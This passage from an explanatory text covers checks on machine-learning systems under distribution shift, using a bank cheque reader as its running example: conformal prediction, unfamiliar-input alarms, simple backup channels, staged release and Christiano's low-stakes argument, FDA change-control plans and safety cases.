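Mehrtens and colleagues warn against relying on single-answer sets, as a bank would if it paid a cheque automatically whenever the set contained one amount, because the guarantee doesn't cover those sets on their own. They recommend *selective classification*, which limits the error rate among the answers the system gives. The bank sets a confidence threshold and counts errors only among the cheques above it. If 3,000 of its labelled cheques pass the threshold and the reader gets them all right, the rule of three gives an error rate below one in 1,000. If a stricter threshold leaves only 300 cheques, all read correctly, the rule gives an error rate below only one in 100. The bank has to choose the threshold using different cheques from the ones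 it counts errors on.

### The guarantee after a shift

All of this assumes that new cheques come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumour detector on slides from three clinics. It met its targets on other slides from those clinics but missed them at two new clinics and when the proportion of slides with tumours changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but somebody has to label that many images for every such change.

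The size of the loss varies enormously. Three studies from 2026 aimed for 90% coverage:

- You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care and grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. With ordinary calibration, the worse-served group missed the target by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points at new hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points in new units of a single hospital. Calibrating each group separately reduced the gap in every comparison, by about two points in a typical one.
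- Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task and by 77.1 on another.
- Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, moved five kidney-disease models from an Indian dataset to American patients. Coverage fell from between 80% and 98% to between 21% and 25%.

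Eniolade's test was deliberately harsh and very small, with 97 patients and seven of the 24 measurements missing, but it is a useful warning of what a failure can look like. One model returned exactly one diagnosis for every American patient and was right for 24% of them. Its sets of possible diagnoses didn't grow when it performed poorly, so a doctor who took a small set as a sign of confidence would have trusted it.

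### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A bank could instead try to recognise unfamiliar cheques and send them to a clerk. Using the ranking argument, it can measure how unusual each of its ordinary cheques looks and set an alarm that goes off for only 1% of them. But it can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar cheques the alarm will catch, because nobody has a sample of kinds that haven't arrived yet.

Suppose that one cheque in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the alarm catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the familiar ones. On a million cheques a day, it would go off about 10,900 times and be right about 900 times. Checking the flagged cheques at ten seconds each would take clerks about 30 hours a day, which is manageable for a bank. A car can't hand over to its passenger every time an alarm goes off if eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

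Software can also flag different inputs as unusual than a person would. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture is. The models assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles.

Detectors that compare whole datasets have a different weakness, because they may not show how much harm a shift will do. Lee ran three standard ones on the eight supply-chain tasks, and they reported a shift on all eight. The strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (a rank correlation of at most 0.19), so a company that acted on the alarm would have withdrawn the unaffected system along with the badly affected ones. Lee forecast the loss better by measuring, before release, how much a model depended on its most important input. This measure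 had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss across the eight tasks for one type of model, but only 0.43 for neural networks, and it also flagged the task that lost only 0.1 points of coverage.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Engineers can place a simple second system beside the complex one to step in when something dangerous happens, rather than when an input looks unusual. At the Sizewell B reactor, the main protection software runs to about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. A second, hard-wired system does much less, but either one can shut the reactor down.

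If two complex systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, engineers can claim only that the combined system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, unless they know how often the two fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that engineers can make a much stronger claim when the backup is simple, because they can estimate the probability that it is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs.

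Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex system does. So

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The probability that the complex system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect, because the backup's design is either perfect or imperfect regardless of the demand. A failure of the complex system on a difficult demand therefore doesn't change the odds that the backup is imperfect.

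Assessors also have to allow for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for these and suggest some cautious values:

$$C + p_A\,p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-2} = 2\times 10^{-5}.$$

That is a failure rate of one in 50,000, which would take 150,000 demands without a failure to show by testing alone. Half of that rate now comes from the shared mistakes, so making the backup a hundred times more trustworthy would lower the total only to about one in 100,000.

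The estimate of $p_B$ has the weakest support. It is based on the backup's simplicity, mathematical proofs and tests that found no failures, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating it. Proofs can also be wrong. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* describes a timing analysis for a communication system used in cars. Researchers "proved" the analysis correct in 1994, and at least 20 million cars relied on it before others found a flaw in 2007, although the flaw turned out not to cause missed deadlines.

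A backup can also raise false alarms, and trying to prevent them can disable the backup. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks couldn't transmit its commands. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

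The filter that sends every cheque the reader scores above 5,000 dollars to a clerk could plausibly be perfect, since engineers can test it on every amount. But it only limits large payments. No simple program can detect that the reader has misread 750 dollars as 150, so this method works only where a simple rule can identify the danger.

### Releasing a system in stages

Any remaining errors will turn up in use, and the bank can control how many cheques they affect. After 3,000 clean test cheques, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is still plausible. If the bank then uses the reader on 3,000 real cheques, that rate would produce about three misreadings, which would cost at most 15,000 dollars because of the 5,000-dollar limit. If the reader makes no errors, the record grows to 6,000 clean cheques, and the bank can process 6,000 more at the same risk. Nine such doublings from the original 3,000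 would take the record past a million cheques.

Releasing an update to a small part of a fleet first limits how many failures follow the first one while engineers work out what went wrong, though it doesn't prevent the first. Cars running Waymo's August 2025 software release drove past stopped school buses, which led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles, or 12 in seven weeks. If only a tenth of the fleet had received the release, there would probably have been one or two citations in that time. However, the problem could also have taken longer to detect, because a tenth of the fleet would have needed 18 weeks, rather than two for the whole fleet, to drive far enough for a 95% chance of at least one citation.

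In *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when this approach is enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let $\rho$ be the most harm that one decision can do and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The harm it can do before correction is at most about $\rho k$. For the bank, $\rho$ is 5,000 dollars. If the bank uses the reader on all its post and takes a week to correct it, $k$ is seven million and the theoretical worst case is 35 billion dollars. If the first stage is limited to 3,000 cheques, the worst case is 15 million dollars.

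Christiano argues that distribution shift is tolerable under this condition because the system does badly only for a while after a shift, then adapts as developers retrain it. The aim is to keep its total excess loss over $T$ decisions, relative to a system that behaves well, on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, so that the average excess loss per decision shrinks over time. Mathematicians have proved such a limit for simple learning problems, but Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect it for neural networks. The argument also needs an accurate score for each decision, which a clerk can supply for a cheque but nobody can supply quickly for a plan to cure cancer.

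Expanding use in stages doesn't help much if one failure would be a catastrophe. If an operator accepts an expected 0.001 catastrophes per stage, then after $N$ clean uses the next stage can be only $N/3{,}000$ uses long. Getting from 3,000 uses to a million would take about 17,000 stages, or 48 years at one stage a day, and the small risks would add up.

Harm can also accumulate without any single bad decision. Christiano imagines a world that changes in tiny steps and still gets worse because people don't understand what the AI systems are doing. A cheque reader that regularly read amounts a few cents too low could cost customers a lot of money before anyone complained.

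### Approving updates in advance

Staged release assumes that developers will correct the system, but a corrected system is a new one and needs testing again. Medical regulators have a particular difficulty with this, because an American manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress authorised the agency to approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

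- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and how users will receive it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker of an eye-screening system limited to one camera model could use a plan to add a second. The protocol might require a minimum sensitivity on photographs from the new camera. The FDA would review this test once instead of reviewing every update, so the test has to be good. D'Amour and colleagues' retina networks suggest that a bad update could pass a protocol that tested only the original camera.

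Small losses can also build up over many updates. If a protocol allows each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by ten points even though each one passes. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test cases for later versions.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case brings all of this evidence together. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, the makers list the events they need to prevent and how often each would be tolerable, collect evidence, and write an argument that connects the two. Part of one for the cheque reader might look like this:

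| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The reader misreads fewer than one ordinary cheque in 1,000 | 3,000 fresh cheques without a misreading | The post has changed since the test |
| The bank never pays more than 5,000 dollars without a clerk's approval | A test of the filter on every amount | Some payments bypass the filter |
| Clerks receive most cheques of an unfamiliar kind | The share caught when testers mixed in foreign cheques | The next new kind is harder to recognise |
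| The bank finds most misreadings within a month | Complaints and random rechecks | Customers rarely report errors in their favour |

The doubts add up, so if the bank is 95% sure of each of the four claims, it may be only 80% sure that all of them are true. British assessors often reject a claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence, because some doubt about the basic assumptions always remains.

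The American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced general AI. The simplest argument on their list is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe. This is much easier to defend for a small network that only reads cheques than for an agent with access to the bank's computers.

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the work on the safety case.

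Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe, because that is what they set out to show. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that most writing on safety cases offered opinions or instructions but no data on whether safety cases work.

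Her criticism is persuasive, but it applies more to how people use a safety case than to writing the argument down. The third column of the table is the one that a bank's own project team has least reason to fill in well. The bank can give that job to someone outside the team, and can decide before testing starts which results would stop the release.
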